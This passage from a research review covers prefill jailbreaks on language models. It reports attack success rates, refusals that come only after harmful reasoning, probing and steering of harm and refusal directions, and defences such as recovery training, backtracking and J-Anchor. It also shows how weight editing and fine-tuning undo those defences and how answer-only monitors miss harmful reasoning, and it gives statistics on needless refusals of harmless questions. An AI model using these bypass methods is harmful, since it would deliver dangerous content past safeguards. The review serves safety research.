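| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32% | 78% |

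Qwen3-Next Thinking scored only 78 percent even after it was edited to remove its refusals, so a response can fall short of the judges' standard without being a refusal. With a prefill, the other two models scored close to their edited versions, but Qwen3-Next Thinking scored 32 percent, far below its edited version. That gap is better evidence of real resistance than the 32 percent alone.

### When the refusal comes after the harm

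For most of the reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. In successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful content typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, and the model often refused in the answer that followed. The researchers counted these responses as successes. They instructed the OpenAI judge to count a refusal only if it came before any useful information. Vega and colleagues had applied a similar rule to models that backtracked within an answer.

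This rule makes sense from a security point of view, because someone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that the harmful reasoning was usually well organised, often as step-by-step instructions or working code. On a service that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal.

It seems fairest to call the late refusal a late recovery in the answer only. The model would probably have refused without the prefill too, but at least some models, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, rarely write harmful instructions in their reasoning without one. An attack success rate that counts this output as simple commitment leaves out the refusal, and a monitor that checked only the final answer would miss the harmful instructions.

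It is also unclear why the model refuses late. It may have reconsidered its reasoning and rejected it. Or it may be refusing the original request much as it would have with no reasoning before it, because safety training has the most influence on the first tokens after the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. An experiment could test this by placing the same harmful text before the answer in some trials and inside it in others. If the model refused only when the text came before the answer, the second explanation would be more likely.

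Gemma-7B seems able to recover without such a break. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis observed that it often wrote that it was about to give instructions, then immediately wrote that it could not, sometimes with little coherence. Some defences train models to do this. All three models they tested sometimes reversed themselves, Gemma apparently the most and Qwen the least, though this ranking is an impression from reading outputs rather than a count. It matches the jailbreak success rates, which were by far the lowest for Gemma and highest for Qwen.

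OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recovered earlier. When Struppek and colleagues inserted text into its reasoning, all the strategies together succeeded on only 25 percent of requests. In most cases the model briefly explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. When they bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the answer, the success rate was 100 percent.

Part of this difference may come from the loss of reasoning. In the baselines, which had no harmful prefill, 115 tries succeeded on 0.6 percent of requests when the model could reason and on 30 percent when it could not. Removing the reasoning raised the success rate slightly more than putting harmful text into it did. But the rate reached 100 percent only when the reasoning was removed and the answer was prefilled, so the reasoning does not account for all of the model's refusals.

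Bypassing reasoning also hurt GPT-OSS 120B's performance on harmless tasks. Almost all the prefill strategies that did this lowered its score on a set of mathematics problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, from 96.2 percent. The model may fail to recover because, without reasoning, it is generally less able to check what it has written. That would matter less for requests that mainly need factual knowledge, which may be why the harmful answers were still detailed.

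Reasoning does not protect every model in this way. When the researchers bypassed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning without adding a harmful prefill, the rate over 115 tries fell from 83 to 14 percent. For Qwen3 32B, it fell from 66 to 9 percent. The rates probably fell because these models had been writing much of the harmful content in their reasoning, where the judges counted it. GPT-OSS seems to use its reasoning to check whether it should answer, while the other two may begin to work out the answer there before they refuse. Experimenters who compare reasoning models with others therefore need to know what each model does in its reasoning.

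Two features of the study limit what it can show about late recovery. The researchers capped responses to the harmful requests at 4,096 tokens, so a model that reasoned at length could hit the limit before refusing. The requests were also mostly for general information and required little reasoning. A harder request might give a model more chances to recover, or to make ordinary mistakes that leave the answer useless. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, though they expect most were.

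Prefills tailored to a particular model worked better than the general ones, even on GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking, two of the stronger models that had shown resistance.

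## Where refusal breaks down inside the model

Attack success rates don't show whether a model that complies after a prefill has detected the harm. To find out, researchers read and change the model's internal state while it runs. Independent researcher Alex Kwon did this for prefill attacks in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, mostly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

### Reading and changing activations

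A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds what the network has computed there so far. Attention lets a position use the activations of earlier positions but not later ones.

A linear probe is a simple classifier for activations. Given an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The dot means multiplying matching entries of w and h and adding the results, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With w = (1.5, −1), b = −1 and h = (2, 1), the sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p is 0.73. If the examples are harmful and harmless requests, p can serve as a harm score.

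A probe can show that an activation contains information about harm, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes. One common intervention is

h′ = h + αd

where d is a direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as h, and α sets the strength.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction, d, by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Erasing d stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

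But chat models mostly refuse harmful requests, so a direction found in this way could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where one is present without the other, such as harmless requests that a model refuses. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because a push towards refusing might itself favour the word "No". *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model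 Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

### Registering harm without refusing

Kwon trained a probe on activations at the last token of the prompt, using ordinary harmless instructions and harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The attack then began each answer with a few words of agreement.

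| Model | Refusal without prefill | Refusal with prefill | Harm score, harmful requests the model answered | Harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.12 |

A prefill cannot change these harm scores. The probe reads the activation at the end of the prompt, and with causal attention, the inserted tokens cannot affect activations that come before them. As Kwon points out, the activation is therefore identical with and without the attack. The experiment does show that the scores were already high. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the requests that the model answered scored as high as those it refused without a prefill, so the attack doesn't depend on requests that the model failed to recognize as harmful.

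A strong prefill reverses almost every refusal, which leaves little variation for the harm score to explain. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29. A randomly chosen refused request had a higher harm score than a randomly chosen answered one 63 to 72 percent of the time, depending on the layer. Request length and the number of alarming words predicted almost nothing about which requests the model refused. The harm signal therefore seems to retain some influence, which a strong prefill outweighs, though 70 requests is a small sample.

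It is less clear that the probe measures only harm. It uses activations from the position where Zhao and colleagues found clustering by refusal, and Qwen2.5-1.5B refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests, so the training examples gave the probe little basis for distinguishing harm from an impending refusal. Two of Kwon's other results suggest that it measures more than refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59 percent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, but their average harm score was only 0.23. SmolLM2 refused only 63 percent of harmful requests, yet the probe separated harmful from harmless ones almost perfectly. Even if the score partly measures readiness to refuse, the model still went from that state to compliance within a few forced tokens.

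The probe is also tuned to AdvBench. Harmful requests from another collection, with different phrasing, scored only 0.49 on average. Training on a second source of harmful requests raised this to 0.89, but the probe then flagged 64 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 12 percent. The comparison between refused and answered requests still holds because both groups come from AdvBench, but it doesn't show that a model registers harm equally strongly regardless of wording.

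### Restoring the missing signal

When a model complies despite a strong harm signal at the end of the prompt, the signal may not be reaching the response. Kwon tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding the harm direction at the response positions, where the prefill had led the model to comply. Refusal rose from at most 7 percent to 48 percent. As a control, Kwon added random directions of the same strength at right angles to the harm direction. These restored refusal on 14 percent of requests on average, with individual directions ranging from 0 to 60 percent. So some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the network, but most of it is specific to the harm direction.

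The next test varied where the signal returned. The 22-token window covered the prefill and the 18 tokens the model wrote after it.

| Where the harm direction was added | Strength at each token | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 3% |
| Whole window | 1 | 41% |
| First half | 1 | 42% |
| Second half | 2 | 6% |
| Whole window | 0.5 | 0% |

Adding the signal to only the first half of the window worked as well as adding it to the whole window. Adding it to only the second half, at double strength, failed. The total signal was about the same as for the whole window, so a smaller total cannot explain the failure. Halving the strength throughout the window removed the effect, which suggests that each position needs a minimum amount. The first half is only 11 tokens, the prefill and roughly seven more, so the result applies to the opening of an answer, not the first half of a long one.

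Within that opening, the forced tokens matter most. In a separate run, adding the direction to both the prefill's tokens and the model's own tokens restored refusal in 57 percent of cases, compared with at most 3 percent when only the model's own tokens received it. This fits a measurement in *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), where the refusal signal fell to the level of harmless requests by the end of a prefill while the harm signal stayed detectable. The prefill's wording also mattered. The harm direction restored refusal in 86 percent of cases after a one-word opening, but in only 6 to 12 percent after a longer one that promised detailed help.

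In another experiment, Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the response with the average activation from harmful requests, and refusal returned to 100 percent. Using the average activation from harmless requests also brought refusal to 100 percent. The harm information in the replacement therefore made no difference, and the recovery is not evidence that a harm signal controls refusal. Either replacement broke the continuation from the prefill, and the model defaulted to refusing.

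A more successful intervention used activations from the model's own refusals. Kwon averaged the activations from the early part of ordinary refusals, subtracted the average for attacked responses, and added the difference to the activations in new attacked responses. The difference was calculated from 260 requests, and adding it raised refusal on 100 others from about zero to 74 percent. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The intervention raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12 to 18 percent. The same procedure reached a 69 percent refusal rate on Phi-3-mini.

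This shows that a model can return to refusing after forced agreement, but it doesn't identify what normally triggers a refusal. The added state comes from text in which the model was already refusing, so it may mostly encode that a refusal is under way. Kwon raises a similar objection to another test in the paper, which found that information about refusal was present but didn't show that the model used it to produce a refusal.

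### Blocking attention to the prefill

Kwon also removed connections from the network, whereas the tests so far add something to it. Preventing the early generated tokens from attending to the prefill raised refusal from 3 to 24 percent. Blocking the same connections later in the response left refusal at 4 percent.

As a control, Kwon blocked prompt tokens that together received about as much attention as the prefill, and refusal stayed at 1 percent. Matching the amount of attention mattered because the prefill received only about 8 percent of it, while a few other tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, received far more. Blocking a random stretch of the prompt could therefore have disturbed the model much more than blocking the prefill.

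Most answers still didn't become refusals. One likely reason is that the model computes its first new token at the last position of the prefill, so this test cannot affect that token, and later tokens can still draw on it. The share of answers with harmful instructions fell further, from 51 to 18 percent, so many responses evidently stopped being harmful without becoming refusals.

Kwon identified refusals by searching for a fixed list of phrases. This worked reasonably well under the full attack, where a manual reading found that 45 of 48 responses without a refusal phrase were harmful. But when the harm signal was partly restored, many of the responses without these phrases were harmless evasions, so the refusal count understated the return to safe behaviour. The position tests also stopped after 18 generated tokens and would have missed the late refusals that other researchers found in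 longer outputs.

### The same dependence without safety training

A prefill might work by suppressing a mechanism that safety training installed, or the model might simply continue from it as it would from any other text. To compare these explanations, Kwon repeated the attention test on base models, which have had no safety training.

| Base model | Harmful content after prefill | Early attention to prefill blocked | Equal attention to other tokens blocked |
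|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Blocking attention to the prefill reduced harmful content in these models, which suggests that both kinds of model depend on the prefill mainly because they use earlier text to predict what comes next. If the prefill worked only by suppressing something that safety training had added, the block should not have had this effect. Safety training affects what happens once that dependence weakens. When the block made the original continuation less likely, 24 percent of the lost probability moved to words that begin a refusal in the chat model, compared with only 3 percent in the base model.

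Results from another base model are also consistent with ordinary text continuation. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested short openings on Olmo-3-7B. Two openings contained the same word and differed only in the text before it, but one led to harmful responses on 42.4 percent of unsafe requests and the other on 0.2 percent. Since this model had no chat training, its familiarity with different kinds of text is the more natural explanation for the difference.

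Base models sometimes refuse too, which complicates the comparison. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that they refused 48 percent of harmful requests and 3 percent of harmless ones, and that in two models the refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues was responsible. One commenter on that post pointed out that those two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, had not been trained on unfiltered web text. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise found neurons in base models that already distinguished harmful from harmless requests. A Qwen base model may therefore contain part of the mechanism that the comparison assumes is absent. Kwon also gave the base models plain text instead of a chat template, so the models differed in prompt format as well as training.

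The main result still holds despite these objections, because the base models complied and depended on the prefill. But the objections make it harder to rule out some additional suppression in chat models. Kwon acknowledges that the 24 percent could come from a suppressed mechanism recovering or from a learned fallback that the prefill never suppressed.

The two explanations may overlap. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* found that steering a model towards a compliant persona suppressed refusal in the late layers. Refusal returned when the researchers added it back in those layers or removed the persona's influence there, but not when they added it in earlier layers. If a response that opens with agreement leads the model to infer a compliant speaker, ordinary continuation could itself weaken refusal.

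### One direction, many parts or a small circuit

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal by erasing one direction, but Kwon found no single component that refusal depended on. Switching off any one of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B left refusal unchanged. On harmful requests with the weak prefill, the best single direction distinguished refusals from answers with an accuracy score of 0.73 (0.5 is chance), while a probe that could combine many directions reached about 0.85.

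The disagreement arises partly because the studies address different questions. The 2024 direction separates harmful from harmless requests, whereas Kwon looked for what separates refusal from compliance among harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that one direction does not fully explain refusal.

*SafeEvo* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a diffuse mechanism. It extracted circuits with less than 1 percent of a model's parameters that refused every harmful request in a new test set. Switching off a circuit while keeping the rest of the model reduced refusal to zero. This could be consistent with Kwon's findings if the circuit contains several parts that can substitute for each other, since removing one head at a time would then have no effect. Kwon also didn't test individual neurons outside the attention heads, so a compact mechanism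 could exist there.

Refusal may also need to build up over several tokens. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that adding a harm direction at one layer of a multilingual model briefly made a refusal more likely, but the effect disappeared within about two layers. Adding the same direction throughout generation did produce refusals. Similarly, Kwon found that restoring the harm signal at one token brought back refusal on only 9 percent of requests.

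### Other attacks and larger models

Jailbreaks that rewrite the request can alter the harm signal, which a prefill leaves untouched. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Assigning the model a persona lowered the refusal signal, rewording the request lowered the harm signal, and disguising it as code lowered both. With the first two attacks, both signals became strong again while the model was writing its harmful answer, but too late to stop it. This agrees with Kwon's weak results in the second half of the window, despite the different kind of attack.

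An answer format can have a similar effect without any inserted text. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found that models refused some hazardous questions when they were open-ended, but almost never refused when they had to answer the same questions by choosing a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply in the middle layers, while a refusal never became likely. Switching off ten attention heads that favoured the letters raised the probability of a refusal from under 1 percent to about 5 percent. The increase is small, but it suggests that commitment to an answer can suppress refusal before the model has written anything.

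It is uncertain how far the small-model results extend to larger models. On the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, Kwon again found high harm scores while refusal fell from 100 to 15 percent. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the prefill reduced refusal only to 24 percent and, unlike in the small models, blocking early attention to the prefill did not restore refusal. Harmful content still depended on the prefill, falling from 16 percent to zero with the block, compared with 23 percent in the control.

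A reasoning model's written reasoning also affects whether it refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering such a model's activations had less effect when its chain of thought stayed fixed than when the model could rewrite it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in reasoning models with poor safety performance, the refusal signal dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. In safer models, the signal dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose. For reasoning models, the transition from reasoning to answer may matter as much as the opening tokens that Kwon studied.

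## Training models to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues attributed shallow safety alignment partly to training data that almost never includes answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. If they are right, adding such examples should teach models to recover.

### Recovery examples

In 2024, Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to write the refusal from there. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is incoherent, because it jumps from harmful instructions to a refusal in mid-flow. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own earlier answers y′ to harmless instructions x′. Training minimises

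0.2 × E[−log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response and E is an average over examples. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training lowered the success rate of a 5-token harmful prefill from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, and that of a 40-token prefill from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. It also helped against an attack it did not include, which adds an optimised string to the user's message and whose success rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent. General quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a reference model dropping from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

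Since training covered insertions of up to 100 tokens, a 40-token test doesn't show whether the model can recover from longer ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested insertions of 500 tokens. A Gemma-2 9B model with recovery training refused 47 to 61 percent of requests, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3 percent for the original model. The test checked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so it would have missed later recoveries. Recovery training therefore has some effect far into an answer, but much less than near the start.

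Recovery training did not protect Gemma-2 against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request. The attack succeeded 94 percent of the time with the training and 92 percent without it. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the trained model needlessly refused 12.8 percent of the questions, compared with 14.0 percent for the original. The researchers report that needless refusals did increase for Llama-2.

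### Learning to start over

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models a way to withdraw what they had written. The model can produce a special reset token and then write a new response. The first attempt stays in the model's context, so it can still inform the second. The software then deletes everything up to the token, and the user sees only the new response.

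In the first stage of training, the model saw a request with part of an unsafe answer and learned to imitate a reset followed by a safe answer. After this stage, Gemma-2-2B reset on only 2.4 percent of the safety test requests and Llama-3-8B on only 0.2 percent. In the second stage, the model learned from pairs of responses to prefer an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe answer over a fully unsafe answer, and to prefer an uninterrupted safe answer over one that reset and became unsafe. The reset rates then rose to 60.6 percent for Gemma and 49.9 percent for Llama.

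Prefill attacks then succeeded on 2.6 percent of requests with Llama, compared with 85.0 percent for a version trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, the figures were 11.6 and 50.4 percent. The researchers hadn't trained the models against this attack specifically, but they had trained them to reset after part of an unsafe answer, which is a similar task. AutoDAN still succeeded on 37 percent of requests with Llama and 60 percent with Gemma, perhaps because its long prompts are very different from the training data.

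The Llama version without resets gave unsafe answers to only 5.2 percent of the ordinary safety tests, but the version that could reset did so on half of them. The researchers infer that it sometimes reset unnecessarily, after safe text. It may also have learned to begin unsafely more often, because the preferred responses in the second stage included an unsafe start. On these tests, resets delayed the visible answer by about a second on average. The models almost never reset on other tasks. General quality, on a ten-point scale, rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

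Later versions delete less text. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), the model returns to where the problem began and replaces only the faulty passage, because discarding several pages for one bad sentence is wasteful. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then how far to go back. All of these methods require the model to recognise the problem, which Zhang, Chi and colleagues expect to be harder for false claims and reasoning errors than for harmful text.

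### Rewarding recovery from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models have more room to recover, but they also tend to follow inserted reasoning, whether it leads to a better or a worse answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted the first 200 words of a small, unsafe model's reasoning into a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The larger model's share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72 to 35 percent. Inserting the larger model's reasoning into the small model raised the small model's share from 14 to 51 percent.

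Their training method, RECAP, uses two kinds of misleading prefill. For harmful requests, the prefill is unsafe reasoning from another model. For harmless requests, it is reasoning that argues for a refusal. The default prefill is 500 words long, and half of the prompts eligible for a prefill receive one. The model continues several times from the same prefill, and each final answer i receives a reward Rᵢ. The training signal for that attempt is

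Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

Suppose one attempt in four recovers and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets a signal of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful continuation more likely, but it isn't applied to the prefill tokens. If every attempt fails, the algorithm discards the prompt. The model must therefore recover occasionally before training can make recovery common. Unlike Qi and colleagues' method, RECAP doesn't supply the text of the recovery.

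The table gives results in percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The middle column is for a control trained with the same prompts and reinforcement learning but no prefills.

| Test | Before training | Training without prefills | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to direct harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
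| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpful answers on XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| Correct answers on MATH-500 problems | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all the gain on direct requests, but not for the gain with inserted reasoning. It also made this model less helpful on harmless questions. RECAP avoided this, probably because its training included needless refusals that the model had to overcome. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar safety gains with inserted reasoning, from 80.5 percent in the control to 98.1 percent with RECAP. Neither method made it less helpful on XSTest.

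Peng and colleagues also varied the prefills used in training. Inserting safe reasoning gave worse results than inserting none, presumably because the model could earn its reward by continuing that reasoning. When they inserted flawed reasoning for every harmful request, the model got no practice at starting safely by itself, so this worked less well than inserting it for only some of them.

These safety scores cover only the final answer. If a model wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused, Peng and colleagues would count the response as safe, whereas Struppek and colleagues would count it as a successful attack. The model that scored 98.7 percent could therefore still have written harmful text in its reasoning. In a harder test, Peng and colleagues replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. The Llama model still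 gave safe answers 98.1 percent of the time. RECAP made visible self-reflection more frequent, but the model had no opportunity for it in this test.

### One planted error in a mathematics problem

Peng and colleagues left flawed mathematical reasoning for future work. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) applied the idea by training Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, some of which came with a first reasoning step containing one error. Some errors were in calculation, such as a wrong sign or a dropped term, and others were in reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

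For testing, GPT-4o mini wrote one flawed step for each of 100 other problems. One step gives each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n / (n − 2) degrees, when the correct formula is 180(n − 2) / n. For the seven-sided polygon in the problem, the wrong formula gives 252 degrees, which is impossible for a regular polygon. A model that checked the result could notice the error even if it did not remember the correct formula.

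| Training | Accuracy without an error | Accuracy with a planted error | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% | 65% |
| Problems without planted errors | 41% | 19% | 46% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% | 57% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% | 61% |
| Both kinds | 41% | 24% | 59% |

Training on both kinds of error gave the highest accuracy when an error was planted, 5 points above ordinary training, without lowering normal accuracy. With only 100 problems, each of these figures has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge this.

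The last column measures recovery more closely, because it compares each model's accuracy with the error to its accuracy without it. By this measure, the untrained model did at least as well as any trained one. The ratio is only approximate, since it doesn't match results problem by problem, but it suggests that much of the trained models' gain over the untrained model came from being better at mathematics. The study used just 150 training steps and two attempts per problem, so it does not rule out a benefit from longer training or a larger model.

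### Restoring refusal without retraining

*Any-Depth Alignment* also introduces a defence that leaves the model's parameters unchanged. At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished answer and ends the copy with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the model continues the original answer.

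With 500 harmful tokens inserted, the method raised Gemma-2's refusal rate to between 79 and 94 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than 25 percent of requests after 100 inserted tokens, but with the method it refused over 95 percent even after 500. This supports the earlier suggestion that models often refuse late because a marker lets them start again.

The marker's position cannot be the full explanation, or the model would refuse harmless requests just as often. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the inserted marker, and these distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5 percent accuracy. Probes on the last token of the answer did worse. In a second version of the defence, the software stops the answer when the probe detects harm. This worked on at least 99.7 percent of the Gemma-2 tests with 500 inserted tokens. Because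 a separate classifier makes the decision, this result shows that the model's activations contain the necessary information, but not that the model itself recovers.

J-Anchor, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, acts on the activations themselves. At the marker before the answer, it measures how strongly the model registers harm and refusal. Both scores use the average for harmless requests as zero and the standard deviation as the unit. The refusal target is then

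target = ρ × max(refusal score at the marker, harm score at the marker)

where ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model. With scores of 2 and 1 and ρ = 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score falls to 4 during the prefill, J-Anchor adds enough of the refusal direction to close the gap of 2. It continues to monitor the score while the model writes. The actual method does this for several directions and layers.

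On 313 harmful requests, a short prefill succeeded 65 to 83 percent of the time against four undefended models, and at most 3.8 percent with J-Anchor. With 500 inserted tokens, J-Anchor reduced the success rate from over 90 percent to 0.3 percent or less on three models, but only to 11.5 percent on Qwen3-8B. It changed accuracy on two sets of 100 mathematics problems by no more than 3 percentage points.

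A control experiment applied the same rule along random directions. On three of the models, between 34 and 50 percent of short prefill attacks still succeeded, so the choice of direction matters for those models. On Gemma 4, random directions reduced success to 0.3 percent. Its refusals may therefore come from disturbing the continuation, as in Kwon's experiment, where activations from harmless requests also restored refusal.

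J-Anchor intervenes only if the model detects some risk before the prefill. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that an attack could prevent this by disguising the request. Yang and colleagues did not test such attacks.

A comparison of J-Anchor with Any-Depth Alignment found far more needless refusals than the original study, which reported 6.2 percent for the inserted marker and 0.4 percent for the probe on XSTest. But the result depends heavily on the judge, as these rates for Gemma 4 show.

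| Defence | Needless refusals, WildGuard as judge | Needless refusals, DeepSeek-Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, inserted marker | 37.6% | 18.8% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 60.4% | 12.8% |
| J-Anchor | 16.0% | 15.6% |

J-Anchor has the lowest rate of needless refusals of the three defences with one judge, and the probe has the lowest with the other. Yang and colleagues also had to train the Gemma 4 probe themselves, because the probe's developers had not released one for that model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that either defence causes fewer needless refusals.

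### How far the learned behaviour extends

A recovery that works at the start of an answer may fail later. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to assess the user's intent, write a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The training conversations contained attacks spread over several user messages, but none had text inserted into the model's reply.

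The researchers then forced the decision in 104 held-out conversations. When the decision was to refuse, even models with only the instructions and no training always replied safely. When it was to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed the reply as well as the decision.

The depth test forced a refusal decision and then inserted the beginning of a harmful reply. A few inserted tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model stayed largely safe after short insertions and weakened gradually as they grew longer. Training helped Qwen3 much less, and with longer insertions the trained version did about as well as the untrained one. The same training method can therefore protect some models against longer insertions than others, and the study doesn't establish why. Ma and colleagues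 designed the defence for attackers who control only the user's messages, so this test goes beyond what they intended it to withstand.

Training also made both models refuse more harmless questions. On XSTest, needless refusals rose from 10% to 20–22% for Llama and from 7% to 17–26% for Qwen3, depending on the reward. Scores on general capability tests barely changed, but those tests did not use the chat format, so they were unlikely to show much of the training's effect.

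RECAP provides the best evidence that models learn more than a response to familiar openings. Its test prefills came from a different model than its training prefills. Peng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on prefills from a Llama model, and it performed as well as when they used prefills from a Qwen model. When they inserted the unsafe reasoning again after the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had recovered, for three rounds in total, it still gave safe answers 97.4 percent of the time. It also answered 79 to 88 percent of unfamiliar attacks in the user's message safely, compared with 52 to 71 percent for the control. These attacks didn't use prefills, so the training must also have affected how the model continued from its own reasoning.

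A simpler explanation could account for part of this. Every prefill in RECAP's training pointed to the wrong response, so a model could earn the reward by ignoring inserted reasoning without evaluating it. Researchers could test this by prefilling sound reasoning on problems that the model cannot solve alone. The reasoning should help a model that evaluates it but not one that has learned to ignore it.

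Training has taught models to recover from many kinds of harmful text, and RECAP also taught them to recover from needless refusals. But there is little evidence so far that such training teaches models to find errors in general, and the mathematics study also gives reason for caution. Harmful answers are usually easy to recognize, whereas a wrong algebraic step can look correct until someone checks it.

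### What the owner of a model can undo

Anyone who downloads a model can continue training it. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful responses to 55.2 percent of test requests. The original model reached 88.9 percent after the same fine-tuning, so recovery training reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

Harmless fine-tuning can also remove the ability to recover. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained the recovery-trained Gemma-2 on ordinary instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate after 100 inserted tokens fell from about 90 percent to 10 percent. Qi and colleagues found that their model withstood harmless fine-tuning well, but they tested it without a prefill. After training on dialogue summaries, it gave harmful responses to 2.1 percent of requests, compared with 23.4 percent for the original model. The results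 may differ because fine-tuning leaves a model able to refuse at the start of a response but not later, although the two studies also used different models and data.

Owners can also edit a model's weights. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe freely available tools that remove the refusal direction from the weights. Their defence makes that direction harder to find and also trains the model to recover from compliant openings, with a new one sampled at every step. It had the best average score of seven defences across eight models, but they did not test it against harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat.

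Other defences depend on software that the owner controls. A reset token protects users only if the software deletes the text before it, and an owner can keep that text or make the token less likely. When Zhang, Chi and colleagues made the token much less likely, their Llama model became twice as unsafe. They assume that attackers cannot do this because the model runs behind an API. Any-Depth Alignment and J-Anchor operate while the model runs, so an owner can run the model without them. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues consider their method realistic mainly for services whose operator controls the software that runs the model.

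## Experiments that insert errors into a model's reasoning

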